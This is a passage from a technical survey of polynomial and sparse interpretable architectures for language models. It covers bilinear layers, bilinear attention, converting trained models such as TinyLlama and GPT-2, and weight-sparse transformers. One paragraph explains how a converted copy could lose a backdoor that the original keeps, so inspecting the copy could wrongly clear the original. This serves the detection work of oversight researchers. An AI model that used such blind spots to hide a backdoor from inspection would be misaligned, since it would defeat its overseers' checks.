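| | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at equal epochs | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Loss at equal time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

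The SwiGLU model reached the bilinear model's final loss in 6% fewer epochs. With equal training time, the gap nearly vanished, because the bilinear model doesn't compute the swish function and so got through more data. Pearce and colleagues conclude that bilinear layers have little disadvantage where data is abundant, and report that the results held at every model size they tried.

However, the tie at equal training time depends on the software. A swish takes very little arithmetic, and much of its running time is spent moving numbers in and out of memory. Well-optimised code avoids this by combining the swish with the neighbouring steps, and Pearce and colleagues note that doing so might change their result. In the runs of Fedus and colleagues, the bilinear model was less than 2% faster per step than SwiGLU, which would not make up for needing 6% more data.

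Riggs's 2026 runs are the largest comparison of bilinear layers with SwiGLU in models trained from scratch. At about 500 million parameters, the two kinds of model needed essentially the same amount of data to reach a loss of 3.0. This is encouraging, although his set-up was not designed to detect a gap of a few percent.

### Image models

In image recognition, the results are more mixed. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* states in its abstract that χ-nets, the stacks of bilinear layers described in the previous section, "retain equal accuracy" compared with standard networks. But a table in its appendix shows that χ-nets are less accurate than ReLU networks at every depth tested on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs.

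| | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| χ-net accuracy | 83.8% | 84.2% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| ReLU network accuracy | 85.7% | 86.4% | 87.3% | 88.0% |
| Gap, in points | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The three-layer χ-net trails its ReLU counterpart by two points, which means it makes about 15% more errors. A χ-net needs four layers to match a two-layer ReLU network. In the appendix, Dooms and colleagues describe the result as near parity, which is more accurate than their description in the abstract.

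The ReLU networks benefited from extra passes through the same data, but the χ-nets sometimes did not. If this holds more generally, a developer with plenty of fresh data could close the capability gap by training longer, but one who had run out of data might not be able to.

Other researchers have obtained better results by designing the whole network around multiplication. *Multilinear Operator Networks* (2024) introduces MONet, an image-recognition network with no activation functions. MONet reportedly outperformed earlier polynomial networks and modern transformers on various image benchmarks. This is good evidence that polynomial networks can do hard image tasks, but MONet has its own kind of layer, and we can infer little from it about replacing parts of a language model.

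### Riggs's test of bilinear attention

Riggs trained four models on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, covering every combination of two feed-forward layers (SwiGLU and bilinear) and two kinds of attention (softmax and bilinear). He counted the batches of data each model needed to reach a loss of 3.0. Only the switch to bilinear attention increased that number. The full tensor transformer, which uses both bilinear components, needed about 4% more data than the standard model.

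The models with bilinear attention were also about 10% larger, because they had a second set of query and key matrices. Larger models usually learn more from each batch, so the 4% increase in training data probably understates the drop in efficiency. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so the tensor transformer used about 14% more compute to reach the same loss (1.10 × 1.04 ≈ 1.14).

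Riggs tried differential attention as a fairer baseline, since it also computes two attention patterns but subtracts one softmax from the other. Its inventors had reported large savings in data and parameters, but in his runs it did about 100% worse. He suspected the scale, the settings or a bug. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, also found no benefit, but their model lost only half a point of average accuracy. Such a large failure in Riggs's runs suggests that his set-up can give very misleading results for an unfamiliar kind of attention, perhaps including bilinear attention.

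The settings are also a problem. Riggs started from modded-nanoGPT, a public codebase that people have tuned to train a model the size of GPT-2 small as fast as possible. In *untie squared relu variant*, a discussion of another activation function, a commenter advised against using modded-nanoGPT for such comparisons because it is "in a sense overfit", and recommended a plainer transformer with learning rates and starting weights tuned separately for each variant.

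Riggs's smaller runs may show this effect. At around the size of GPT-2 small, the tensor variants did much worse than the standard model. Riggs thinks the difference between the two sizes is more likely to come from the code's settings, which favour softmax attention at the size they were tuned for, than from tensor transformers catching up as they grow. But that explanation also weakens the good result at 500 million parameters. If the settings were no longer well tuned for the standard model at that size, the 4% gap is between two poorly tuned models, and tuning both could widen or narrow it.

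Tuning does not always make up for a weak design. Fedus and colleagues tried 25 configurations of one transformer variant that had done badly with their default settings, and only two did better than the defaults. The best lowered the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still well above the standard model's 2.182. They argue that a useful change should work without much tuning.

Riggs also set aside the difference in speed. Softmax attention ran much faster in his tests because it used a kernel, a program written for a particular kind of chip. He had no comparable kernel for bilinear attention and did not want to write one, so he assumed that both took the same time per step. That assumption is reasonable for comparing the two designs given equal engineering effort, but it leaves out the extra time bilinear attention would take to run today.

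Allowing for all this, Riggs estimated that his version of tensor attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax attention. This range is his judgement, not a statistical interval. The optimistic end relies partly on long inputs, where bilinear attention can save a lot of computation, and partly on the hope that someone will find a better variant. He calls his own variant the second-dumbest, after squaring a single attention pattern.

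### Why bilinear attention can be cheaper on long inputs

Softmax attention compares every position with every other, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the work. Bilinear attention can avoid this because its scores are products of dot products. Let q₁ and q₂ be the two query vectors at the current position, and k₁ and k₂ the two key vectors at an earlier one. The weight between the positions is

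(q₁·k₁)(q₂·k₂) = (q₁ ⊗ q₂)·(k₁ ⊗ k₂),

where ⊗ lists every product of an entry of the first vector with an entry of the second. For example, [a, b] ⊗ [c, d] = [ac, ad, bc, bd]. If each query and key has d entries (the head size), the longer vectors have d² entries.

This makes the weight a single dot product, so the model can do the sums in a different order. It can keep a running total of (k₁ ⊗ k₂)vᵀ, where v is the value vector at each position, instead of computing a weight for each earlier position. The total is a d² × d matrix. At each new position, the model adds one term to the matrix and multiplies the matrix by q₁ ⊗ q₂ to get the output, without revisiting earlier positions. Softmax attention can't use this shortcut because no finite list of products reproduces its exponential exactly.

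For a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words), the work in each attention head of size d grows as n²d for softmax and as nd³ for the running total, so the running total needs less arithmetic when n is greater than d². For a head size of 128, Riggs gives a break-even point of 1,600 tokens, but 128² is 16,384. At a million tokens, the running total would need about a sixtieth as much arithmetic as softmax, ignoring constant factors.

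The corrected figure makes the advantage much less relevant to ordinary training. According to *Scaling Context Requires Rethinking Attention* (Gelada, Buckman and colleagues, 2025), developers mostly trained language models on texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens and used longer texts only late in training, if at all. Much of that range is below the break-even point, where it would be better to compute the attention weights directly. That takes about 50% more multiplications than softmax attention because there are two sets of scores.

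Attention also accounts for only part of a model's computation. For a model the size of GPT-2 small, Gelada and colleagues calculate that operations involving the weights outnumber attention operations by eight to one at 1,024 tokens, and that the ratio is reversed at 65,536 tokens. Reducing the computation attention needs would therefore save little on short texts and a great deal on very long ones.

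The running total also takes up memory, about 2.1 million numbers per head at a head size of 128. Softmax attention stores 256 numbers per position (a key and a value), so it needs less memory for texts shorter than about 8,000 tokens.

Gelada and colleagues achieved such savings on real hardware. Their power attention raises a single score to a power p, and p = 2 gives the squared attention that Riggs calls the dumbest variant. They process the text in blocks, using direct attention within a block and the running total between blocks. With p = 2 and about 64,000 tokens, their kernels ran 8.6 times faster than Flash Attention, the standard fast program for softmax attention.

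### What the limited rank gives up

The table that reduces the compute bilinear attention needs also limits what the attention can express. The attention weights form a grid, with a row for each attending position and a column for each position it attends to. The grid's rank is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a mixture of the others. With a head size of 1, the bilinear weight is a number for one position times a number for the other, so every row is a multiple of the same row, and all positions spread their attention in the same proportions. With a head size of d, the rank is at most d².

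Softmax has no such ceiling, so its grid can have as many independent rows as there are positions. At a head size of 128, the ceiling for bilinear attention is 16,384 rows, so it only affects texts with more positions than that. This is also the break-even length, because the running total saves arithmetic only when the text has more positions than the table has rows.

Strictly, this ceiling applies to the grid before the model hides later positions, but the running total has much the same limit in practice. A table with 16,384 rows cannot store more than 16,384 independent value vectors if the model must be able to retrieve each one exactly.

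Kumar, Buckman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Transformations for Symmetric Power Transformers*, tested how much such limits matter. They trained models similar to GPT-2 small with attention raised to the power 2, on texts of 256 to 8,192 tokens. The models fell further behind softmax attention as the texts grew longer. This effect was much weaker with the power 4, which gives a much larger table. Kumar and colleagues think the table's limited capacity is a key cause.

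Adding a gate closed the gap by letting the model forget old material, which made room in the table. Gelada and colleagues' power attention has a similar gate, and it reached a lower loss than softmax attention for the same amount of computation on texts of 65,536 tokens. They measured how well the models predicted general text but didn't test them on tasks.

This is more encouraging for low-compute attention than for polynomial networks. The gate that Kumar and colleagues use is a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Both teams also divide each row of weights by its sum. Neither the sigmoid nor the division is a polynomial, so the best results for this family come from models that lack some of the property that makes weight-based analysis possible. Nobody has shown that a purely polynomial gate would work as well.

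### Can bilinear attention focus?

Softmax is good at picking out one position from many. Suppose one relevant position has a score of 10 and 10,000 irrelevant ones each have a score of 1. Softmax gives the relevant position about 45% of the total weight, while squaring the scores and dividing by the sum of the squares gives it about 1%. A bilinear model can compensate, but it has to learn to score irrelevant positions near zero or to make positive and negative weights cancel.

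Experiments with polynomial attention show the same tendency. *Power-Softmax* (2024) develops such attention for models that run on encrypted data. Attention was spread fairly evenly over the text with a power of 4 and was much more concentrated with a power of 12. A higher power would therefore help bilinear attention focus, but it would also raise the degree of the polynomial and make the running total far larger.

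Losing the division in softmax may matter less. *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* (2025) reports replacing the denominator with a vector norm, a measure of a vector's length, in models with the Llama 2 design. Their loss followed that of ordinary softmax models almost exactly. So the weights in a row probably don't have to sum to one, as long as something else limits the size of the output.

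A model can also lose the ability to focus with only a small rise in its loss. Zhao and colleagues tested a range of changes to a 1.2-billion-parameter transformer and measured loss and average accuracy on twelve tasks. Replacing softmax with a separate sigmoid for each score raised the loss by only 2.4%, but accuracy fell from 48% to 32%. The model did just as badly at 3 billion parameters. Another change to softmax raised the loss by 3% and lowered accuracy by six points.

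Zhao and colleagues did not test bilinear attention, and they used the same settings for every variant, which may have hurt some of them. Replacing softmax also isn't always harmful. Softpick, the variant that did best at 1.2 billion parameters, sets small attention weights to exactly zero, and its rows do not sum to one. The ability most in doubt for bilinear attention is focusing sharply on a single position, and Zhao and colleagues think Softpick avoided the other variants' failures because it can still do this.

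These results are a serious problem for Riggs's 4% figure, because he measured only loss. On a loss of 3.0, a 2.4% difference is only 0.07. A tensor transformer could come that close to a standard model and still be much worse at looking up a name or a number from earlier in the text. Bilinear feed-forward layers are less risky, because Zhao and colleagues found this mismatch between loss and accuracy mainly when they changed the attention. The feed-forward variants they tried did about as well as SwiGLU or slightly better.

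### Large numbers and low precision

Developers save money by training with low-precision numbers, such as FP8 and FP4, which use 8 or 4 bits each and cover a narrow range. Multiplying two large activations can produce a number outside that range. *PowLU* (2026) identifies this problem in SwiGLU, whose output grows roughly as the square of a large positive input, creating outliers that can destabilise training. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) cites evidence that gated layers in general amplify outliers.

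A bilinear layer would probably have at least as much trouble as SwiGLU. Swish shrinks large negative numbers almost to zero, turning −10 into about −0.0005, so SwiGLU produces big products mainly when the entry on the swish branch is positive. A bilinear layer passes on the full −10. Bilinear attention is even more sensitive to the size of its input, since doubling the input multiplies the output by 32 (2⁵) unless something rescales the numbers on the way.

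Engineers have found remedies for SwiGLU, but not all of them suit a polynomial network. *PowLU* replaces the activation with one that grows more slowly, which would bring back an elementwise nonlinearity. Another remedy rescales the large values, and the network still computes the same polynomial if a later step undoes the rescaling. It is unknown whether rescaling would be enough for a tensor transformer in FP8, because nobody has published such a run.

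### The missing scaling law

The most important unknown is how the loss in capability from switching changes with model size. Developers usually answer this kind of question with scaling laws. They train models of each architecture with increasing amounts of compute, tune each model properly and fit a curve to the losses for each architecture. They can then estimate how much more compute one architecture needs to match the other, and whether that ratio grows or shrinks with scale. No one has published such a comparison for bilinear layers, bilinear attention or the two together.

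A single measurement can't show how the extra data requirement changes with scale. Suppose tensor transformers do need 4% more data at 500 million parameters. If that figure grew by half with every tenfold increase in compute, it would be about 20% after four such increases. If it halved each time, it would be too small to notice. Riggs's runs are compatible with either trend, and DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, has about 671 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as his models.

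The performance gap between two types of feed-forward layer can change with scale. *Training nGPT* (2026) compares SwiGLU with squared ReLU, which is ReLU followed by squaring, in models of up to 30 billion parameters. SwiGLU's advantage grew with model size, reaching 1% of the training loss. Zhao and colleagues had found that squared ReLU matched or slightly beat SwiGLU at 1.2 and 3 billion parameters, but they used a different kind of transformer and measured accuracy on tasks. Squared ReLU resembles the bilinear layer because it also multiplies linear functions of the input, though only where they are positive. SwiGLU could therefore also outperform bilinear layers in larger models, even though Riggs found the two tied.

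Training can also fail completely in large models. Zhao and colleagues found that changing where normalisation was placed significantly improved accuracy at 1.2 billion parameters, but at 3 billion, training broke down in all three attempts. Because of cases like this, they recommend repeated runs, tests on tasks and a stability check at a second size before trusting a new architecture. So far, no comparison of a full tensor transformer with a standard model meets all three conditions.

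For language models that replace both the standard feed-forward layers and softmax attention, almost all the evidence on performance comes from Riggs's runs. Advocates sometimes make the evidence sound broader. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues write of "mounting evidence" that polynomial models can be competitive with the best standard ones, and cite Shazeer as well as Pearce and colleagues. But the language models in those two comparisons had bilinear feed-forward layers and ordinary softmax attention.

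The evidence is incomplete partly because gathering more has not been a priority. Riggs spent about $500 on computing for all his experiments, then returned to interpretability, which he considers more urgent. He estimated that four or five people work full-time on these architectures, and said that if there were a hundred, a few should work on scaling laws.

All of these comparisons used models trained only to perform well. Researchers might also have to train a tensor transformer to be easy to understand, and Riggs expects this to reduce its capabilities further.

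## Could an existing model be converted instead?

The models compared in the previous section were all trained from random weights, so a developer who already has a finished model would have to repeat all of its training to adopt one of these architectures in the same way. Changing the model's nonlinearities during fine-tuning, a short period of further training, needs less compute. Researchers have done this separately for feed-forward layers, normalisation and attention, with quite different results.

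### Straightening the swish

Swish has an adjustable form, swish_β(z) = z / (1 + e^(−βz)), and most current models use β = 1. At β = 0 the exponential equals 1 for every z, so the function is z/2. A SwiGLU layer D(swish(Lx) ⊙ Rx) then becomes ½D(Lx ⊙ Rx), which is a bilinear layer once D absorbs the ½. All three matrices keep their shapes and trained values, except that D is halved.

The layer's output still changes a good deal. Swish can also be written as

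swish_β(z) = z/2 + (z/2) · tanh(βz/2),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Lowering β to zero removes the second term. With β = 1, an entry of 4 gives 3.93 and an entry of −4 gives −0.07. With β = 0, they give 2 and −2. Entries close to zero hardly change, since 0.1 gives 0.0525 before the conversion and 0.05 after it.

This conversion works only for gated layers. In a classic two-matrix layer, making the activation function linear would remove the only nonlinearity. Llama and Mistral models use SwiGLU, which is gated, so this limit matters less for recent models than for older ones such as GPT-2.

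### The TinyLlama experiment

Pearce and colleagues tried the method on TinyLlama-1.1B, an open model already trained on 3 trillion tokens. They lowered β steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 120 million tokens of fine-tuning, then trained the resulting bilinear model on another 280 million. The text came from FineWeb, which differs from TinyLlama's original training data, so some of the improvement during fine-tuning would come from adapting to the new text. To account for this, they trained a control on the same amount of text with β kept at 1. The bilinear model ended with a loss about 0.05 higher than the control's, and the gap was still shrinking.

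The run used one graphics card and about one token for every 7,500 in the original training. The from-scratch comparisons in the previous section gave smaller gaps, of 0.009 to 0.016. They used different models and texts, but they suggest that the conversion's gap could be narrowed further.

In their earlier paper, Pearce and colleagues had compared two ways of converting the same model, setting β to 0 at the start or lowering it gradually throughout. Both reached the same loss after about 105 million tokens, so a gradual schedule may not be necessary. They also reported these losses on held-out FineWeb text:

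| Model | Fine-tuning tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original TinyLlama | none | 2.559 |
| Control, still SwiGLU | 105 million | 2.294 |
| Bilinear | 105 million | 2.450 |
| Bilinear | 500 million | 2.354 |

The converted bilinear model's loss was 0.156 higher than the control's after 105 million tokens. After 500 million, it was 0.060 higher than that of the same control, which had stopped improving by 105 million. Without the control, the conversion would have looked like an improvement on the original model. Pearce and colleagues concluded that a converted model reaches the loss expected of a model that was bilinear from the start. That conclusion seems too favorable, because the gaps were smaller in the from-scratch runs, though further training might justify it.

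*Tensor Methods for Language Models*, however, says that giving Llama 3 8B bilinear layers would require pre-training it from scratch, because the change removes SwiGLU from the architecture. The TinyLlama result is good evidence against this as a general rule, since removing the swish left the trained matrices in place and modest fine-tuning brought the loss close to the control's. A weaker version of the claim could still be true, because nobody has shown that a converted model can fully match its control or that its weights are as readable as those of a model trained as bilinear.

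The converted TinyLlama was not a polynomial as a whole, because it kept its softmax attention and normalisation. The longer run used a single schedule, and Pearce and colleagues did not report downstream task performance or an eigenvector analysis of the converted layers. Their evidence for simple structure in language models comes from models that were bilinear throughout training, and in their image classifiers the readable patterns depended partly on noise added during training. A converted layer might also have only a few large eigenvalues, or it might keep a structure that suited swish but is hard to read as a polynomial. Repeating the analysis on the converted TinyLlama would test this and take little compute.

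### Removing normalisation

Normalisation layers rescale the vector at each position before other layers use it. In GPT-2, they subtract the mean of the vector's entries and divide by their standard deviation. That division is not a polynomial operation, and it makes the effect of each part of the network depend on all the other parts that add to the same vector.

*You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) showed that the smallest GPT-2 model can do without these layers after fine-tuning on 500 million tokens. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues extended this to all four GPT-2 sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). They replaced the standard deviation with a fixed number, its average over many positions, which turns the layer into a linear map plus a constant. Doing this in every layer at once damaged the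 model irreparably, so they removed the layers one at a time and let the model recover in between. They also added a penalty that encouraged vectors at different positions to have similar spreads.

The next table compares the results with those of control models that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept their normalisation. The losses were measured on held-out text similar to the fine-tuning data.

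| Model | Control | Without normalisation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

These gaps are about as small as TinyLlama's. Baroni and colleagues expected longer fine-tuning to close them, but they stayed roughly constant, so more training may not eliminate TinyLlama's remaining 0.05 gap either. Scaling up was also harder than it looks from the table. An early version of the recipe worked on GPT-2 Small but failed on larger models, and even the final version needed resource-intensive tuning to keep runs from collapsing.

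The converted GPT-2 XL also failed badly on some unusual text. On The Pile, a broad collection of text, its average loss was 130, compared with 2.44 for the original model. A tiny fraction of the sequences caused almost all of the difference, and the two models' losses had similar ranges on 99.9% of the data. After Baroni and colleagues filtered out sequences with tokens that never occurred in the fine-tuning data, the converted model's loss was 2.40 and the original's was 2.37.

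The conversion made one kind of analysis exact. Researchers often estimate how much each attention head contributes directly to a prediction by treating the normalisation as fixed. In the original GPT-2 Small, this estimate was off by about half the true effect on average. Without normalisation, the error was zero. The conversion did not improve the accuracy of a different method, which estimates how swapping some activations for others would change the output. Baroni and colleagues attribute that method's remaining errors to the network's other nonlinearities.

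### Replacing softmax

Attention is the most studied of these conversions, because softmax attention takes a lot of compute on long texts. Researchers usually replace it with linear attention, which uses a product of feature vectors instead of the exponential. Like bilinear attention, this lets the model keep a running total. They normally train the new layers by distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. *ET* (2026) lists several such methods for language models, including some that match the outputs of the old attention layers and others that work in stages.

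Conversion can make a model much worse. In *Degrees of Freedom for Linear Attention* (2025), the best converted GPT-2 had a loss of 3.97, compared with 3.36 for the original. The 0.61 increase means the converted model typically gave the correct token a little over half the probability that the original did. Two older methods produced losses of 5.60 and 8.16. *On-the-Fly Adaptive Distillation of Transformer to Dual-State Linear Attention* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to mismatches between the old and new attention patterns, which vary by layer and head.

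Better conversion methods help the new model retain more of the original's performance. *Attention to Mamba* (2026) notes that direct distillation into its final design often fails to preserve the teacher's performance, so it converts the Pythia models, a family of open transformers, in two stages, with linear attention as the intermediate step. Another common solution is to keep softmax in some of the layers, and *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (2025) offers a way to choose which ones. Keeping those layers makes sense when the goal is to save memory and time, but it leaves non-polynomial steps in the middle of the network, which hinder weight-based analysis.

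The most impressive conversion is Manifest AI's *Brumby-14b-base*, a 14-billion-parameter model built from Qwen3-14B. It replaces all the softmax attention with power retention layers, which belong to the same family as the power attention that Gelada and colleagues developed at the company. Brumby scores 0.89 on ARC, a set of science questions, compared with 0.94 for the original. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scores 0.88, compared with 0.84 for the original, though the extra training data may explain the higher score. These results show that a large model can remain useful without softmax attention, but not that it can become a polynomial, since the published power attention keeps a division and a non-polynomial gate.

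Cryptographers have come closer to a fully polynomial model because they need one for homomorphic encryption. This encryption lets a server run a model on encrypted text without decrypting it, but the main schemes allow only additions and multiplications. Softmax and normalisation are especially hard to adapt, according to *Converting Transformers to Polynomial Form for Secure Inference Over Homomorphic Encryption* (2023), because they involve divisions, exponentials or square roots and act on whole vectors instead of single numbers.

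In *PowerSoftmax*, Zimerman, Adir and colleagues (2024) raise each attention score to an even power and divide by the sum of the results. This has the same trainable parameters as softmax attention, so they can copy a pretrained model's weights and fine-tune briefly, which reduces the performance gap without necessarily closing it. They then train the model further to keep the inputs to the remaining non-polynomial steps within a narrow range, and replace those steps with polynomial approximations. They report that their largest polynomial model, with 1.4 billion parameters, has reasoning abilities comparable to those of a standard transformer of the same size.

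That is strong evidence that polynomial language models can be capable, but it helps interpretability less than it might seem. Approximating a division accurately can require a high-degree polynomial, and each such approximation raises the degree of the whole network. The approximations are also reliable only within the range that training enforced. Researchers who read the resulting coefficients would partly be studying the approximation method.

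Nobody appears to have published a conversion from softmax to bilinear attention. One difficulty is that bilinear attention needs two sets of query and key matrices, and a standard model has only one. Copying the existing set into both places would square each score, so a score of −5 would receive as much weight as a score of 5. Softmax gives the −5 almost no weight, so the converted model would need a lot of fine-tuning. Nor has anyone tried to convert the feed-forward layers, normalisation and attention of one model together into low-degree polynomials, so we do not know whether the losses from each conversion would add up or compound.

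### Replacing a model or explaining it

If a developer deploys the converted model and retires the original, the two don't need to work in the same way, because the weights that researchers analyse are the weights in use. The converted model only has to be capable, safe and readable. The developer would need to repeat the tests that the original passed, because fine-tuning on general text could weaken earlier safety training. Replacing the original is the better use of conversion and saves most of the cost of training from scratch, but the developer has to accept whatever capability gap remains.

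Developers may prefer to keep the original model deployed and use the converted copy only to explain it. They would then need evidence that both models compute their answers in the same way, and similar losses are not enough to show this. Pearce and colleagues warn that the conversion "may alter knowledge and circuits in a way we cannot predict", and recommend using and studying the bilinear variant itself.

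GPT-2 is a clear example of such a change. Some neurons in its last feed-forward layer regulate the model's confidence through the final normalisation layer. Baroni and colleagues identified the same top three of these neurons in GPT-2 Medium before and after the conversion. Fixing each neuron at its average value made the original model's predictions worse but had no effect on the converted model. The converted model was also overconfident, although its loss was only 0.025 above the control's. Someone who studied only the converted model would have wrongly concluded that the original GPT-2 Medium does not use these neurons.

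The problem is worse for hidden behaviour. If the original contains a backdoor and the fine-tuning text never includes its trigger, fine-tuning would not reward the copy for preserving the backdoor, and the changes to the weights might break it. Researchers could then inspect the copy thoroughly, find nothing, and wrongly conclude that the original has no backdoor. Testing both models on ordinary text would not reveal the difference, as the rare failures of GPT-2 XL illustrate. Tensor similarity could not reveal it either, because the original is not a polynomial.

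A converted copy has one advantage over a bilinear model trained separately. Each neuron in the copy comes from a particular neuron in the original, so researchers can disable matching neurons in both and compare the effects. They also need a control, an unconverted copy given ordinary fine-tuning, because such fine-tuning alone weakened the confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium. With these checks, the copy could be a useful source of hypotheses. For example, a researcher might see in its weights that two features combine to produce a third, then intervene on the original to test whether the same happens there.

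Such tests would support individual findings but would not prove that the two models agree everywhere. Other researchers try to keep a closer link to the original model. Some fit polynomials to an unchanged network, while others train linear maps between a dense model and a sparse one that is easier to interpret.

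## How do other architectures built to be interpretable compare?

Polynomial architectures allow an exact description of how a network combines its inputs, but they don't push training towards few parts or towards parts with a recognisable meaning. Other interpretable architectures force some part of the network to be readable, usually by keeping most of its weights or activations at zero, but they keep the standard nonlinearities. Among these, the sparse models that researchers connect to dense ones with linear maps make the most of the network readable. The other designs make much less of it readable, but they need less compute and researchers have tried them on larger models.

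### Forcing most weights to zero

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes transformers trained on Python code with most of their weights held at zero during training. In an ordinary feed-forward layer, every neuron reads every entry of its input vector. A neuron that can read only a few entries is easier to explain, and spreading one concept over many entries benefits the network less.

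After each training step, the researchers kept the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started by keeping all the weights and gradually lowered the share they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at several points in the network. The models otherwise resemble GPT-2, with softmax attention and GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU.

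To study particular behaviours, they wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, a pruning algorithm searches for the smallest set of nodes that can do it while every other node is frozen at its average value. A node is a single neuron or a channel that a layer reads or writes. The nodes that remain form the circuit, and its size is the number of nonzero weights connecting them.

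Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in dense models that predicted code about equally well. Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse test, freezing only the circuit and leaving the rest of the model running, and performance on the task fell sharply.

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and nine weights. One neuron in the first feed-forward layer is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines which mark the model predicts.

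A circuit for closing nested lists allowed a stronger test. It measures nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, then uses an attention softmax as a threshold. This average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the researchers predicted that the full model would fail on long lists, and it did. Dense models of similar capability failed in the same way.

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day working through each by hand. They hope that researchers will eventually read such circuits from the weights without choosing a task first. That seems feasible for the quotation-mark circuit, whose main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network. The six channels in the list circuit have 283 connections, and components left out of its description have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone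 could easily trace that circuit without data from the task.

### Do the circuits describe the real model?

Pruning can also produce a tidy circuit that the full model does not use. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and confirmed that their circuits were usually smaller than a dense model's. He then pruned for a nonsense task that required continuing a sentence about a girl with "when" and a sentence about a boy with "is". The resulting circuit had about 30 nodes and was right more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing between "she" and "he", needed about ten nodes. The model could hardly have learned the nonsense rule from stories, so pruning must have created it by choosing which nodes to freeze.

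Another of Drori's tasks used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The correct pronoun matches the first name's gender, but in the sentences used for pruning it was also always the opposite of the second name's gender. These two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. The full model got 81% of those sentences right, so it could distinguish the rules, but many of the pruned circuits got almost none right because they used the opposite of the second name's gender.

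Drori blames the pruning algorithm and draws no conclusion about sparse training. He also froze nodes at zero instead of at their averages, which he thinks may have made his circuits less faithful. The eigenvectors of a bilinear layer avoid this particular problem because a fixed calculation derives them from the weights, without searching for any combination that solves a task.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided pruning by studying one weight at a time on general text. For each weight, they did the following:

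1. Set the weight to zero and record where in the text the model's predictions change most.
2. Show those places to a language model, which proposes up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'".
3. Restore the weight only where a rule applies, which should bring back most of the lost performance.
4. Restore it only where the rule does not apply, which should bring back very little.

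They rejected any rule that applied to more than half of the text, then tested the best rule for each weight on text not used to choose it. In the stricter version, a weight had to pass reliably across ten separate samples. The percentages below are shares of the nonzero feed-forward weights they sampled.

| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
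| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a standard dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract gives 12 to 31% for the sparse models, which is more than the strict test supports. Switching the language model that writes the rules changed some percentages by up to 30 points, but the order of the four models never changed, so the advantage of sparse models looks real. Weights with larger effects were easier to explain, and about a quarter of the high-impact weights in the sparse models passed the strict test.

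For a neuron that responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights, the method found separate rules for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. But most of the rules depend only on the current word and its neighbours, and they describe when a weight matters without explaining what it computes. In contrast, a bilinear layer's weights give the exact computation but not what the inputs mean or when they occur.

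### What sparsity costs

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar capability. Riggs's runs suggest that a tensor transformer needs about 14% extra compute to train. Even if that figure is several times too low, tensor transformers need far less extra training compute than sparse models.

Much of the difference comes from hardware. On an Nvidia H100 chip, the units that multiply dense blocks of numbers can do about 989 trillion operations per second, but the other units can do only about 60 trillion. Nonzero weights scattered through a matrix do not form dense blocks, so the fast units mostly multiply by zero. Better software and training methods could recover some of the lost speed. Gao and colleagues argue that even specially designed chips would not eliminate the loss, because each weight would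 need its own route to the circuitry that uses it.

Weight-sparse models have also been hard to scale. Widening a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its capability and its circuits, but scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability remains an unsolved problem. Training for longer improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

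They conclude that nobody is likely to build a frontier model this way. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao says the method has a "terrible cost" and describes having to train a special model as a downside, which his team accepts because the resulting circuits are so clean.

### Bridges to an existing model

Because of this drawback, Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with a set of bridges, one before each attention layer and each feed-forward layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which turns them back. Both apply a linear map, and the encoder then keeps only the largest values.

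Besides ordinary prediction, the training has two aims. Activations that cross a bridge should match the real activations on the other side. Switching from either model to the other partway through, by way of a bridge, should also give an output close to the dense model's.

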